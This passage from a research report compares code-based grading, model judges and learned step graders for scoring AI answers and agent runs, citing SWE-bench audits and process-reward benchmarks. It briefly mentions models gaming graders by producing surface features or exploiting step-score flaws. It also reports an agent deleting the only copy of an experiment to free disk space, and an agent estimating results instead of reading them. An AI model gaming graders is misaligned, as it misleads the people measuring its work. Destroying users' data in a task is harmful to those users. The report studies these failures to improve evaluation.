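|---|---|---|---|
| Written rubric, applied by the model judge Qwen3-30B | 52% | 76% | 62% |
| Best program without text tools | 53% | 82% | 75% |
| Best program overall | 53% | 91% | 75% |
| GPT-5.5 choosing directly, without a rubric | 64% | 90% | 79% |

These results somewhat overstate how well the code performs, because they are the best scores from nine programs, and a different program came first on each benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 with text tools wrote the program that scored 91% on arguments, but its program for medical answers scored only 42%. On *HealthBench*, even the best program's 53% is too close to 50% to rule out guessing.

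The comparison with the written rubric also depends on the judge. When a smaller model, Qwen3-14B, scored each criterion from 1 to 10 instead of answering yes or no, the written rubric reached 90% on ArgQuality, about the same as the best code. This was partly because the scores produced fewer ties than the yes-or-no verdicts. Code has a clearer lead on HelpSteer, though a better judge might narrow that gap too.

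The gain in speed is less doubtful. The model judge took an average of 1.69 seconds per example, while the fastest programs took 0.009 seconds and were 192 times as fast. Programs that used text tools were slower, and those from the setup that reached 91% on ArgQuality were only 13 times as fast as the judge. Sometimes code was fast because it did very little. Gemini 3.5 Flash wrote some empty or nearly empty functions where it was supposed to call text tools, and its accuracy on HealthBench fell to 43%.

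Dhole and colleagues also found a function that declares a maximum of 20 points although its parts add up to 19. Their published code has other faults. The same function gives an answer to a harmless question only one of the four points for handling harmful requests, so no such answer can score above 16. It also treats "should" and "should not" in one answer as a sign of contradiction, although every answer with "should not" also contains "should". GPT-5.5's code for arguments awards two points for having a conclusion if it finds the letters "so" anywhere, even inside "person".

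A maximum that is set too high matters only if there is a fixed pass mark. Faults like these are easier to find and correct than a model judge's biases, provided someone reads the code. The code is crude but ranks arguments well, which suggests that it mostly detects features that tend to accompany quality, such as length and connecting words. Dhole and colleagues warn that a model could learn to produce these features without the quality. All three benchmarks consist of single written responses, so the accuracies may not carry over to agents' trajectories, which include tool calls and files.

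### Code changes that pass their tests

Code-based grading is most established in software. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 problems from open-source projects, an agent must fix a reported problem by changing the project's code, and succeeds if the change passes a set of tests. In March 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an experiment on how many of these changes the projects' maintainers would accept.

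Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, of which 265 had passed the tests and 31 had failed. They also reviewed 47 changes written by people. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. METR never put two attempts at the same problem in one batch, so the maintainers couldn't compare them side by side.

The projects had merged all 47 human changes before the study, but the maintainers now accepted only 68% of them. To adjust for how strict and inconsistent the reviewers were, METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests, compared with 35 points before it. Even with the adjustment, the maintainers would not have merged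 roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

With only 47 human changes, the baseline could plausibly lie anywhere between 55% and 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between about 16 and 30 points. So there is good evidence that the tests were too generous, but the exact size of the gap is less certain.

The maintainers rejected some changes for failing to solve the problem or for breaking other code. Better tests could have caught these faults. They rejected others for poor code quality, such as needless length or failure to follow the project's conventions. The tests weren't meant to measure code quality, but a company that has to maintain the code for years would care about it.

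METR doesn't conclude that agents can't write acceptable code. The agents had one attempt each, while human developers usually revise their work after feedback, and better instructions might have fixed many of the faults. The maintainers also lacked the automatic checks they normally use, and may have recognised some of the human changes. The newest model in the experiment was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, so the gap may differ for current agents.

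### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also be too strict. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* described an audit of 27.6% of the benchmark's problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited problems, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject working solutions. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's problems were invalid.

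METR found wrongly rejected changes much less often than OpenAI did. Its maintainers reviewed the 31 changes that had failed the tests, across 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected change for only one problem. The two results are compatible because OpenAI deliberately looked where faulty tests were most likely. METR also used a higher standard, because a change had to be good enough to merge as well as work correctly.

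OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated these under human supervision, and five software engineers reviewed each one separately. The agents' review found 200 broken tasks, and the engineers' review found 249.

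Some tests required details that weren't in the instructions, such as a particular way to implement a feature. Other tests covered so little of the feature that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the reviewing agents chose it in 4.1%. Some instructions left out necessary requirements, and others suggested the wrong behaviour. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

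OpenAI has an interest in blaming its models' failures on faulty tests, but it also reports tests that are too easy, which make its models look better. The best models now pass 80.3% of these tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, these models must be passing broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark. Some of these passes may be deserved, but the score can't show which.

With enough care, tests can be reliable. *GameEngineBench* (2026), which sets agents 110 programming tasks in a game engine, revised its tests and instructions after examining failures in trial runs. It then froze the tests and had every agent start again. Regrading all 1,210 submissions gave the same verdicts, and two experts who reviewed 195 of the submissions agreed with every verdict. However, the experts judged whether the work met the specification, which is an easier standard than whether they would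 want to maintain the code.

A test result can also inform a model judge instead of deciding the score. In *sudo L7* (2026), a benchmark of senior-level software work, 44 of the 60 tasks come with tests or other automatic checks. The judge receives the results, reads the transcript and can run the code itself. It treats a failed test as evidence that something may be wrong, and can discount the failure if the test already failed before the agent changed anything. This could keep some faulty tests from distorting the score, but it makes the score subject to the judge's errors again.

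### Professional work scored by code

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies code-based scoring far beyond software. The benchmark has 960 task types from 55 professional fields, including finance, radiology, manufacturing and animation. Experts drew the tasks from their own professional projects. Code alone decides the score in 93.2% of the released task types, and a model judge takes part in the other 6.8%.

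Most tasks have conditions that the work must meet before it can earn any points. In one manufacturing task, an agent programs a machine tool to cut a part. If a simulation shows the tool colliding with something or cutting too deep, the score is zero. Otherwise, a program compares 10,000 points on the surface of the simulated part with a reference part:

score = 0.70 × (share of points within 0.3 mm) + 0.30 × (share of points within 2 mm)

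If 80% of the points are within 0.3 mm and 95% are within 2 mm, the score is 0.56 + 0.285 = 0.845. The collision rule works like the override in the invoice example, because an accurate shape can't make up for a broken machine.

For numerical work, the program stores the correct value of each field and the error it allows. In a task on moulding plastic parts, the agent had to run a simulation and report pressures, times and weights to within 1% of the reference values. Claude Opus 4.7 set up the simulation but estimated some results instead of reading them from the finished run, and scored 0.476. The check caught bad estimates without using the trajectory, but an estimate that happened to fall within 1% would have passed.

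A radiology task shows how little a format check can establish. For each of nine chest X-rays, the agent had to choose the better of two readers' markings. It delivered all three required files, with an entry for every case, but scored only 0.333 against the reference answers. The trajectory showed that the agent had examined only a few of the images in detail.

Code alone often can't grade images, videos or prose. In one finance task, a program scores the workbook, and a model judge grades the written part against a rubric. For images, Sun and colleagues ask the judge narrow yes-or-no questions, such as whether two screenshots of a game show the same map layout, and code combines the answers. They avoid asking for an overall opinion because judges change when their developers update them and often can't tell nearly correct work from correct work.

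The 93.2% figure may not apply to professional work in general, because the benchmark favours work with a checkable product. Sun and colleagues redesign or drop any proposed task that can be scored only by asking a model whether the result looks right. A committee of experts reviews each reference answer and tolerance, which should prevent many faulty checks. But people had also screened SWE-bench Verified for faulty tests, and OpenAI still found many.

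Under the strict scoring, the best agent in the paper's main results, Codex with GPT-5.5, earned full marks on 24% of tasks. On the later leaderboard on Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam* page, Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 38.2%, but its average score is 63.2%. An agent can therefore do much of a task correctly and still fail at least one check.

### Which criteria suit code?

Code is best at checking a criterion when experts can describe every acceptable answer in advance and the program can get the facts it needs from a reliable source. "The euro figure is within 1% of the amount at the documented rate" meets both conditions, provided the program reads the rate from the original document. "The memo explains why this rate applies" doesn't meet the first, because there are too many good explanations to describe in advance, and a program that looks for keywords would accept bad ones.

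Even a suitable criterion needs testing on work of known quality. *VerifierBench* (2026) tests checking programs on 222 tasks, using correct solutions, valid variants, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the program. It measures separately how much good work a program accepts and how much bad work it rejects, since a program that accepts everything would score perfectly on the first measure. For the invoice, a valid variant might write the amount as "EUR 50.909" in the continental style. An attempt to fool the program might list both €48,696 and €50,909 so that the program finds the right one.

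*Veritas* (2026) uses another simple trial for checkers that grade agents' changes to a database. It copies an agent's run without the last action that changed the database, and adds a run in which the agent did nothing. If the original run was correct and its last change was necessary, a checker that also passes the shortened copy has failed to detect the missing change. The paper found defects in the official checkers of six benchmarks, so even published checkers may need this trial.

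Rewriting a criterion so that code can check it can also change what the criterion measures. For *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of office work, a coding agent turned experts' rubrics into programs and looked for mismatches between the two. Experts then inspected the code criterion by criterion and rewrote subjective criteria as properties a program can check. For example, "the memo is easy for a busy manager to use" might become "the decision appears in the first paragraph". A program can check the new version reliably, but a memo can meet it and still confuse the manager. If the goal is for the manager to understand the memo, the rubric should keep the original criterion and have a person or a model judge apply it.

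## How does a learned grader score a reasoning step?

Developers train learned step graders on labelled examples because nobody can write a rule for every way that reasoning can go wrong. The grader takes in the task and the steps so far, and gives the latest step a score between 0 and 1, usually meant as the probability that the step is correct. Researchers first developed these graders for mathematics, where solutions are short and the final answer is easy to check.

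### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind published the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained models on GSM8K, a collection of primary-school word problems, and measured how often a model's final answer was wrong and how often a solution with the right answer still contained a wrong step.

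A model rewarded only for right answers gave wrong answers 23.5% of the time, about the same as the 22.3% for a model trained to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. But among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of the first model's had a faulty step, compared with 11.4% of the second's. One of these solutions correctly doubled a number but explained that "there are 2 days in a day". The size of the gap in faulty steps is uncertain because the raters often disagreed. Both raters saw an error in 7.9% of the first model's right-answer solutions, and at least one did in 31.7%. The 19.8% is the midpoint of those two figures.

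Uesato and colleagues also trained graders to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. For the step grader, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. The researchers trained the outcome grader only on whether final answers were right.

The solutions chosen by the step grader had the wrong answer in 14.1% of cases, compared with 14.8% for the outcome grader. Faulty steps behind right answers were also about equally rare, at 3.5% and 4.4%, so the human step labels brought little benefit. The outcome grader was trained on answer labels, but its verdicts matched those labels only 77% of the time and the step labels 85% of the time, so it had apparently learned to check steps. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a sound step is easier than working out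 the answer. They warn that this may not hold outside mathematics, where a bad step can sometimes help to produce a highly rated result.

Step labels worked much better when OpenAI used harder problems and far more data. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to competition-style problems for *Let's Verify Step by Step*. In this dataset, known as PRM800K, people marked each step as positive, negative or neutral, and stopped at the first negative one. Neutral steps included suggestions that were valid but poor.

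Lightman and colleagues mostly showed annotators solutions that had a wrong answer but a high score from the current grader, because the grader must have missed an error in each one. In a smaller experiment, labeling solutions selected this way was about 2.6 times as efficient as labeling randomly chosen ones.

The finished grader then chose one of 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems, and its choice had the right answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome grader and 61.3% for taking the most common answer. The step and outcome graders had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a smaller comparison in which only the type of label differed. The grader trained on step labels did better again, though the large step grader had supplied those labels instead of people.

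These percentages measure how well a grader picks right answers, not how well it finds wrong steps. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The grader accepted a solution that counted five ways for both bags to end up as they started. There are ten, because Bob has two balls of the colour he received and could return either one.

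### Three sources of labels

Asking people to mark each step is the most direct way to get labels, but they have to be able to follow the reasoning. Lightman and colleagues accepted only annotators who agreed with the researchers' marks on at least 75% of test questions.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, found a way to label steps without people. They cut a solution off after the step in question, had a language model finish it several times, and counted how many of these continuations reached the known answer. The count can become either of two labels:

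soft label = continuations that reach the right answer / all continuations

hard label = 1 if at least one continuation reaches the right answer, otherwise 0

If 2 of 8 continuations end correctly, the soft label is 2/8 = 0.25 and the hard label is 1. Wang and colleagues trained their grader on hard labels, which were simpler to use, and labelled about 440,000 solutions this way.

They also marked 160 steps from GSM8K by hand. The hard labels agreed with these marks 86% of the time when a large model made four continuations per step, but agreement fell when it made more. Extra continuations make it more likely that a wrong step gets a good label. For example, if the model recovers from a wrong step in 10% of its continuations, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% with four continuations and 1 − 0.9⁸ = 57% with eight.

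The remaining option is to have a stronger model mark the steps. This needs no known answer, but the grader may learn the stronger model's mistakes along with its judgment. Mathematical proofs now have a more reliable source of step labels. *LeanPRM*, published in October 2026, uses labels from Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, to train a grader for proofs in ordinary language. This avoids both expert marking and reliance on a model's judgment, but few steps in a legal memo could be stated formally enough for Lean to check.

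### A good chance of success from a bad step

Labels from repeated continuation estimate how likely the work is to end well from a given point, which can differ a lot from whether the latest step is correct. In the invoice case, the agent uses the wrong exchange rate at step 4. If half of the continuations correct the rate, the soft label is 0.5, although the step is wrong. For the smaller invoice of $54,000, the wrong rate leads to the same decision as the right one, so nearly every continuation could end well and step 4 would get a label close to 1. A correct step can also get a label of 0 if the model that continues the work is too weak to finish it.

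Using a better model can make the problem worse. *Athena* (2025) reports a trial in which a reasoning model, which reconsiders its work as it goes, wrote the continuations. The method labelled more than 98% of steps as correct because the model usually reached the right answer even after a mistake.

The chance of success is still useful for deciding whether to continue a run or start again, but it is less useful for an auditor, who wants to know whether the agent used the documented rate.

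Repeated continuation is harder with agents. The method has to return to the same point many times, but an agent can't schedule the same payment eight times in a live system or take back an email to a supplier. Developers can use a simulated payment system that resets after each attempt, provided it behaves like the real one. They also need to know the right result. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) points out that although continuation means people don't have to mark each step, the labels still depend on a reference answer. A memo has no single right wording, so another grader would have to judge each finished memo and would add its own errors.

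The number of continuations also rises quickly as solutions get longer. At eight per step, a seven-step solution needs 56 continuations and a 100-step agent run needs 800, each of which may take a long time. Developers can't always label the actions directly instead. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that whether a single agent action is correct is often unclear, so researchers have to estimate it from what happens later.

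### Finding the first error

The most common test of whether a grader can find a wrong step is *ProcessBench*, by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024). It contains 3,400 solutions by twelve models to problems ranging from primary-school to Olympiad level. The grader has to identify the first wrong step or mark every step as correct. Steps after the first error don't count, because people can reasonably disagree about whether a valid calculation from a wrong number is itself wrong.

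The score combines the share of flawed solutions in which the grader finds the exact first error with the share of sound solutions that it accepts.

F1 = 2 × (accuracy on flawed × accuracy on sound) / (accuracy on flawed + accuracy on sound)

This F1 differs from the one in *PaperBench*, and researchers usually report it out of 100. A grader that accepts every solution gets 0, since it never finds an error. A grader that finds 29.8% of first errors and accepts 86.1% of sound solutions gets 44.3, well below the simple average of 58.

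Three annotators with doctoral-level training in mathematics marked each solution, and up to two more joined if the first three disagreed. Zheng and colleagues discarded the roughly 30% of solutions on which no three annotators agreed. *ProcessBench* therefore leaves out many of the solutions that were hardest to agree on, and a grader's score is weak evidence of how it would handle them. Even among the solutions that were kept, the first three annotators had agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed ones from Omni-MATH, a collection of Olympiad-level problems.

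The marking also showed that solutions with the right answer can contain reasoning errors. This was true of 3.5% of the right-answer solutions to the primary-school problems and 51.8% of those to the Omni-MATH problems. The solutions came from models that are now old, so the rates may differ for current ones.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, used *ProcessBench* to compare the three sources of labels. They trained the same small Qwen model on each, with these F1 scores:

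| Source of labels | Training samples | Primary-school problems | Omni-MATH | Average of all four problem sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated continuation | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Stronger model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

Human labels gave the best average with less than a third of the data. Repeated continuation worked best on the easiest problems and worst on the hardest, where models more often reach right answers through wrong steps. The first two rows use the same solutions, so the difference between them must come from the labels.

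When the three graders instead chose the best of eight solutions, their ranking reversed. The grader trained on continuation labels picked a right answer 65.9% of the time, the one trained on a stronger model's labels 65.3%, and the one trained on human labels 64.9%. The differences are small, and taking the most common answer did better than all three, at 66.2%. A grader can score well on this kind of test by picking right answers even if the reasoning behind them is wrong, so the test can't show which grader would catch the exchange-rate error on the $54,000 invoice.

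Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping a solution for training only if repeated continuation and a stronger model gave the same location for the first error, which left about 40% of the data. Two graders trained on data filtered this way scored 73.5 and 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. The larger one also found the error in 64.5% of the Omni-MATH solutions that had a right answer but faulty reasoning, compared with 1.2% for a grader trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data.

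### Graders that write a critique

The graders described so far give a score without an explanation. Newer graders write a critique of the step before they score it. They can redo a calculation before giving a verdict, and a person can read the critique to see what they checked.

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) first prompted reasoning models to check solutions without extra training. The models sometimes got stuck in loops or solved the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and changing a few words of the instruction could move F1 by three or four points. The researchers then had one reasoning model write many critiques of solutions from PRM800K, and kept 1,000 whose verdicts matched the human label on every step.

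These critiques involved about 8,000 human labels. A score-only grader built on the same model was trained on about 712,000 labels, yet the grader trained on the critiques beat it by up to eight F1 points on *ProcessBench*. Most of the skill came from the reasoning models, and the human labels served mainly to filter out bad critiques. When Khalifa and colleagues filtered by checking only the verdict on the final answer, they kept nearly twice as many critiques but got a substantially worse grader.

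The critique-writing grader also did better outside mathematics, by 8% when it chose answers to physics questions and by 4.5% on programming problems. The physics test had only 86 questions, so the 8% gain amounts to about seven questions.

Critiques also have drawbacks. They take longer to produce than a single number, and the scores tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which makes it hard to tell a doubtful step from a terrible one. A grader is also more likely to mark a step wrong if it has marked an earlier one wrong. In the invoice case, it might reject step 5, a valid inference, because it had rejected step 4.

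Several later methods change what the critique contains or how the grader learns to write it. *GenPRM* (2025) adds code that the grader can run to check a step, which would suit the currency conversion. It beat earlier step graders on *ProcessBench*, again with extra computation. *StepWiser* (2025) trains a critique-writing grader on labels from repeated continuation, and *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one without known answers. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) reported that rewarding a grader only for correct verdicts on final answers also improved its written checks of the steps. This is consistent with what Uesato and colleagues found in 2022.

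*GPRM* (2026), from November, judges a step partly by what happens afterwards. Its critique covers whether the step is correct, whether it serves the task and whether later steps use it sensibly. This could help it grade exploratory steps, whose value is often clear only later. But the grader needs the rest of the run to score a step, so it could not stop the unapproved payment at step 6 unless something first simulated the remaining steps.

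### Results in 2026

General reasoning models have scored well on *ProcessBench* from the start. In January 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported a score of 87.9 for the general model o1-mini and 78.3 for their own best grader. Current models are much better at mathematics, so *ProcessBench* is probably too easy to separate the best of them. Progress among specialised graders has been less clear. In September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still found the 2025 Qwen grader the strongest overall of those it compared, and concluded that step labels remain particularly important for this test.

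Skill at checking mathematics doesn't carry over well to other reasoning. *LSR-Ben* (2026), a test from May, measures how well graders find errors in logical and scientific reasoning, using the same F1 score.

| Grader | Mixed | Deductive | Inductive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen mathematics grader (72B) | 36.7 | 36.7 | 35.8 |
| GPT-5.5, prompted to find errors | 60.6 | 35.2 | 61.1 |

The Qwen grader is the one that scored 78.3 on *ProcessBench*. On the mixed problems it accepted 90.5% of sound solutions but found the first error in only 23% of flawed ones, so its low score comes mostly from leniency. GPT-5.5 did much better on two of the three sets and slightly worse on deduction.

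Finding the first error is also harder than judging a single step, because a grader has to accept every earlier step as well as reject the wrong one. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 classified 94.1% of steps correctly on artificial problems of seven to ten steps, but found the first error only 82.5% of the time. If its mistakes were independent, a grader with 94.1% accuracy per step would find a first error at step 5 74% of the time (0.941⁵), and one at step 40 only 9% of the time. Real mistakes aren't independent, so these figures are rough, but long agent runs do give a grader more chances to go wrong.

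### From step scores to one score

To compare whole runs, a developer has to combine each run's step scores. Suppose a grader gives the seven steps for the $56,000 invoice scores of 0.95, 0.97, 0.96, 0.30, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80. The lowest score correctly points to step 4. The table compares this run with a longer one in which all 40 steps are sound and each scores 0.98.

| Method | Invoice, 7 steps | Sound run, 40 steps |
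|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.09 | 0.45 |
| Minimum | 0.30 | 0.98 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores and treat the product as the probability that every step is correct. This penalises the invoice run heavily, partly because the consequences of the error lower the product too. It is 0.27 after step 4 and 0.09 by the end. Multiplying also penalises long runs. With a pass mark of 0.5, the sound 40-step run would fail, while a three-step run with scores of 0.95, 0.60 and 0.95 would pass with 0.54.

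The minimum avoids this problem by using only the lowest step score, but a single unfairly low score can then give a good run a low overall score. In Lightman and colleagues' tests, the product led to a right answer in 78.2% of cases and the minimum in 77.6%. Their solutions were much shorter than many agent runs, where the difference between the two methods could be far larger.

The mean is the least sensitive to a single bad step. If a disastrous step with a score of 0 replaced one of the 40 sound steps, the mean would fall only from 0.98 to 0.96. An agent could also raise its mean by adding easy steps. *VeriGate* (2026) warns more generally that models trained on step scores can exploit a grader's flaws.

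The right way to combine step scores also depends on how the grader learned. If it learned from repeated continuation, each score already estimates the chance that the whole run will succeed, so multiplying the scores counts the same risk several times. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked better for such graders, while the product or minimum worked better for graders trained on labels from people or a stronger model. For the invoice, the last score is 0.80, so the run would pass despite the error at step 4. Researchers don't always combine scores this way. To choose among solutions, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) multiplies the step scores of *Math-Shepherd*, which learned from continuations, and takes the minimum for several other graders. Two papers can therefore report different results for the same grader even if its step scores are identical in both.

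## How accurate are learned graders and model judges on the steps of agents?

Whatever method a developer uses to combine step scores, the result depends on whether the grader can tell good steps from bad ones. This is harder for an agent's steps than for steps in mathematics. A line of mathematics either follows from the lines above it or doesn't, and the grader can check this from the page alone. An agent has to act before it knows what it will find, so a search can be sensible even if it finds nothing.

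Whether an action does harm can also depend on facts that the action doesn't reveal. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and cleared the largest directory it could find. This is a normal way to free space, but the directory held the only copy of a long-running experiment. The outcome check still counted the task as solved.

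Evidence about whether a step was correct sometimes appears late or not at all. Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* that the next screenshot often shows whether a click worked, but only later actions may show whether it was the right click. *CUARewardBench* (2025), a test of graders for agents that operate ordinary software, includes an agent that correctly compressed an image to under 600 KB. The grader couldn't confirm the result because no screenshot showed the file size.

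Knowing which steps are valid also tells you less about the result in agents' work than in mathematics, where it nearly always tells you whether the answer is right. According to the theory in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, training a grader on results alone should teach it less about steps when steps and results are weakly connected. Consistent with this theory, the method raised a small model's score on *ProcessBench*, a mathematics benchmark, from 60.3 to 85.2, but raised its accuracy at finding an agent's first error only from 43.7% to 49.1%.

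### Three labels and a rule for dependent errors

That second test used *AgentProcessBench*, which contains 1,000 trajectories from five models that each attempted the same 200 tasks. The tasks come in equal numbers from four older benchmarks: questions that require several Wikipedia articles (HotpotQA), web research (GAIA), sequences of tool calls (BFCL) and customer service under a company's policy (τ²-Bench). People gave each of the 8,509 steps one of three labels:

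| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and moves the task forward | Reading a tool's reply correctly; fixing an earlier error |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little or no effect | Trying a valid web address that returns an error; restating the plan |
| −1 | Wrong or harmful | Inventing evidence; breaking a policy; repeating a failed action unchanged |

The neutral label is there because agents often have to learn how a system works by trial and error.

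Once an agent makes a mistake, every later step that depends on it also gets −1, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something the mistake doesn't affect. In the invoice case from the first section, the first three steps therefore count as right and the last four as wrong. If the agent had noticed the wrong rate at step 5 and redone the conversion, step 5 would have gotten +1.

The rule makes labels more consistent, but it also counts one mistake four times. *AgentProcessBench* therefore reports two measures:

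step accuracy = steps that get the same label from the grader and from people / all steps

first-error accuracy = runs in which the grader and people place the first error at the same step, or both find none / all runs

The two can differ a lot, as these invented graders show:

| Step of the invoice case | Correct label | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Reads the policy | +1 | +1 | +1 |
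| 2. Reads the invoice | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 3. Finds the exchange rate | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| 4. Converts at the wrong rate | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| 5. Concludes that no second approval is needed | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| 6. Schedules the payment | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| 7. Writes the memo | −1 | +1 | −1 |

Both graders match five of the seven labels, a step accuracy of 71%, but only grader A finds the first error, so it would be much more useful to someone fixing the agent. First-error accuracy also has a weakness, because a grader that never reports an error is still marked correct on every flawless run.

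### How far the annotators agreed

Two people labelled each trajectory separately and then settled their differences by discussion. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, with a kappa of 0.767.

Pilot studies had shown that people labelled the more complex tasks inconsistently, so the researchers gave the annotators official solutions and suggested labels from DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The help may have raised these figures, since two people who see the same suggestion may agree because of it. But the annotators didn't just copy the models, whose labels matched the final ones only 66.9% to 72.1% of the time.

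To check for subtler influence, a separate group relabelled 100 trajectories without the models' suggestions. Their labels matched the originals on 84.06% of steps. The paper concludes that the suggestions mainly made the work easier and introduced little bias. That seems reasonable, though the five-point drop could reflect some influence. 84% is probably the fairer benchmark for an automatic grader, since the grader gets no suggestions either.

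### Too many good marks

*AgentProcessBench* tested 20 models as graders, including these:

| Grader | Step accuracy | First-error accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% |
| GPT-5.2 Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 71.0% | 57.5% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 55.9% | 38.9% |

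Gemini's step accuracy is close to the 84% people reached without suggestions. But the paper's counts imply that giving every step +1 would score about 63%, and eight of the eleven models the paper classes as open-source did worse than that. Gemini's first-error accuracy is lower than its step accuracy. In about a third of runs, it missed the first error, put it at the wrong step or reported an error in a flawless run.

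On the longest quarter of runs from each source, the models' step accuracy fell by about 4 to 13 points and their first-error accuracy fell by about 11 to 22 points.

Gemini and the best Qwen model both gave +1 too often. They found neutral steps the hardest to recognise and often labelled them +1, perhaps because the value of a search may depend on whether the agent later uses what it found. Mislabelling neutral steps lowers step accuracy only slightly, since they make up at most about a tenth of the steps from any source. Missed errors are more serious. The models overlooked small factual errors in long texts, and could miss, for example, a rate of 1.15 where an earlier document gives 1.10. They also failed to notice when an agent kept repeating a failed action. Sometimes they invented a requirement and then marked a correct step wrong for breaking it.

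### Why weak agents can look good

A weak agent can still have a high share of correct steps. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents in *AgentProcessBench*, yet a relatively high share of its steps were correct. It often gave up early on hard tasks, before it could make more mistakes.

The rule for dependent errors strengthens this effect. Suppose a weak agent takes two correct steps, makes a mistake and stops, so 67% of its steps are correct. A stronger agent takes four correct steps, makes a mistake at step 5 and builds on it until step 10. Only 40% of its steps are correct, although it got further before going wrong. Ranking agents by their share of correct steps would put the weaker one first.

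### Using step labels to choose a run

Step labels can still help choose among several attempts at one task. In an experiment on GAIA, an agent attempted each question eight times and a grader picked one attempt. The grader either took the first attempt it judged successful or used its step labels to choose among all those it judged successful. The table shows how often the chosen attempt had the right answer.

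| Grader | Verdict on the result only | Result, then steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 37.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 35.9% | 50.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, with reasoning | 56.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.6% | 58.5% |

Adding the step labels helped all five graders, but only three beat the 49.1% accuracy of taking the most common answer, which needs no grader. The percentages fit a test of just 53 questions, in which case Gemini's gain comes from a single question. The best result, 64.2%, is more convincing because it is eight questions better than taking the most common answer. It is still well below 77.4%, the share of questions for which at least one of the eight attempts was right.

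The rule for dependent errors seems to have helped DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning, whose result fell from 64.2% to 50.9% when it judged each step without carrying earlier errors forward. The version without reasoning did slightly better when it didn't use the rule, perhaps because it was worse at working out which steps an error had affected.

### Newer models and longer runs

The models in these experiments date from around the start of 2026. Later tests use different runs, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they don't suggest that newer models have solved the problem.

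Rahman and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on Traverse, their benchmark of software and computer-use runs. It has about 31 steps per run, compared with 8.5 in *AgentProcessBench*. No model found the first mistake in more than 26.8% of the software runs or 32.3% of the computer-use runs, and accuracy fell further as runs got longer. Ambiguity doesn't seem to be the main reason for the low accuracy, because two human annotators largely agreed on where the first mistake was (kappa of 0.73).

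Finding these mistakes matters because agents usually do not recover from them. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues analysed, agents solved the task after a first mistake 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of runs they never detected the mistake.

Training helped more than model size. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, on labelled runs, and it found the first mistake in a run more accurately than all six larger models. It also worked on scientific tasks, which were not in its training data. When Scout chose among an agent's attempts, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repairs.

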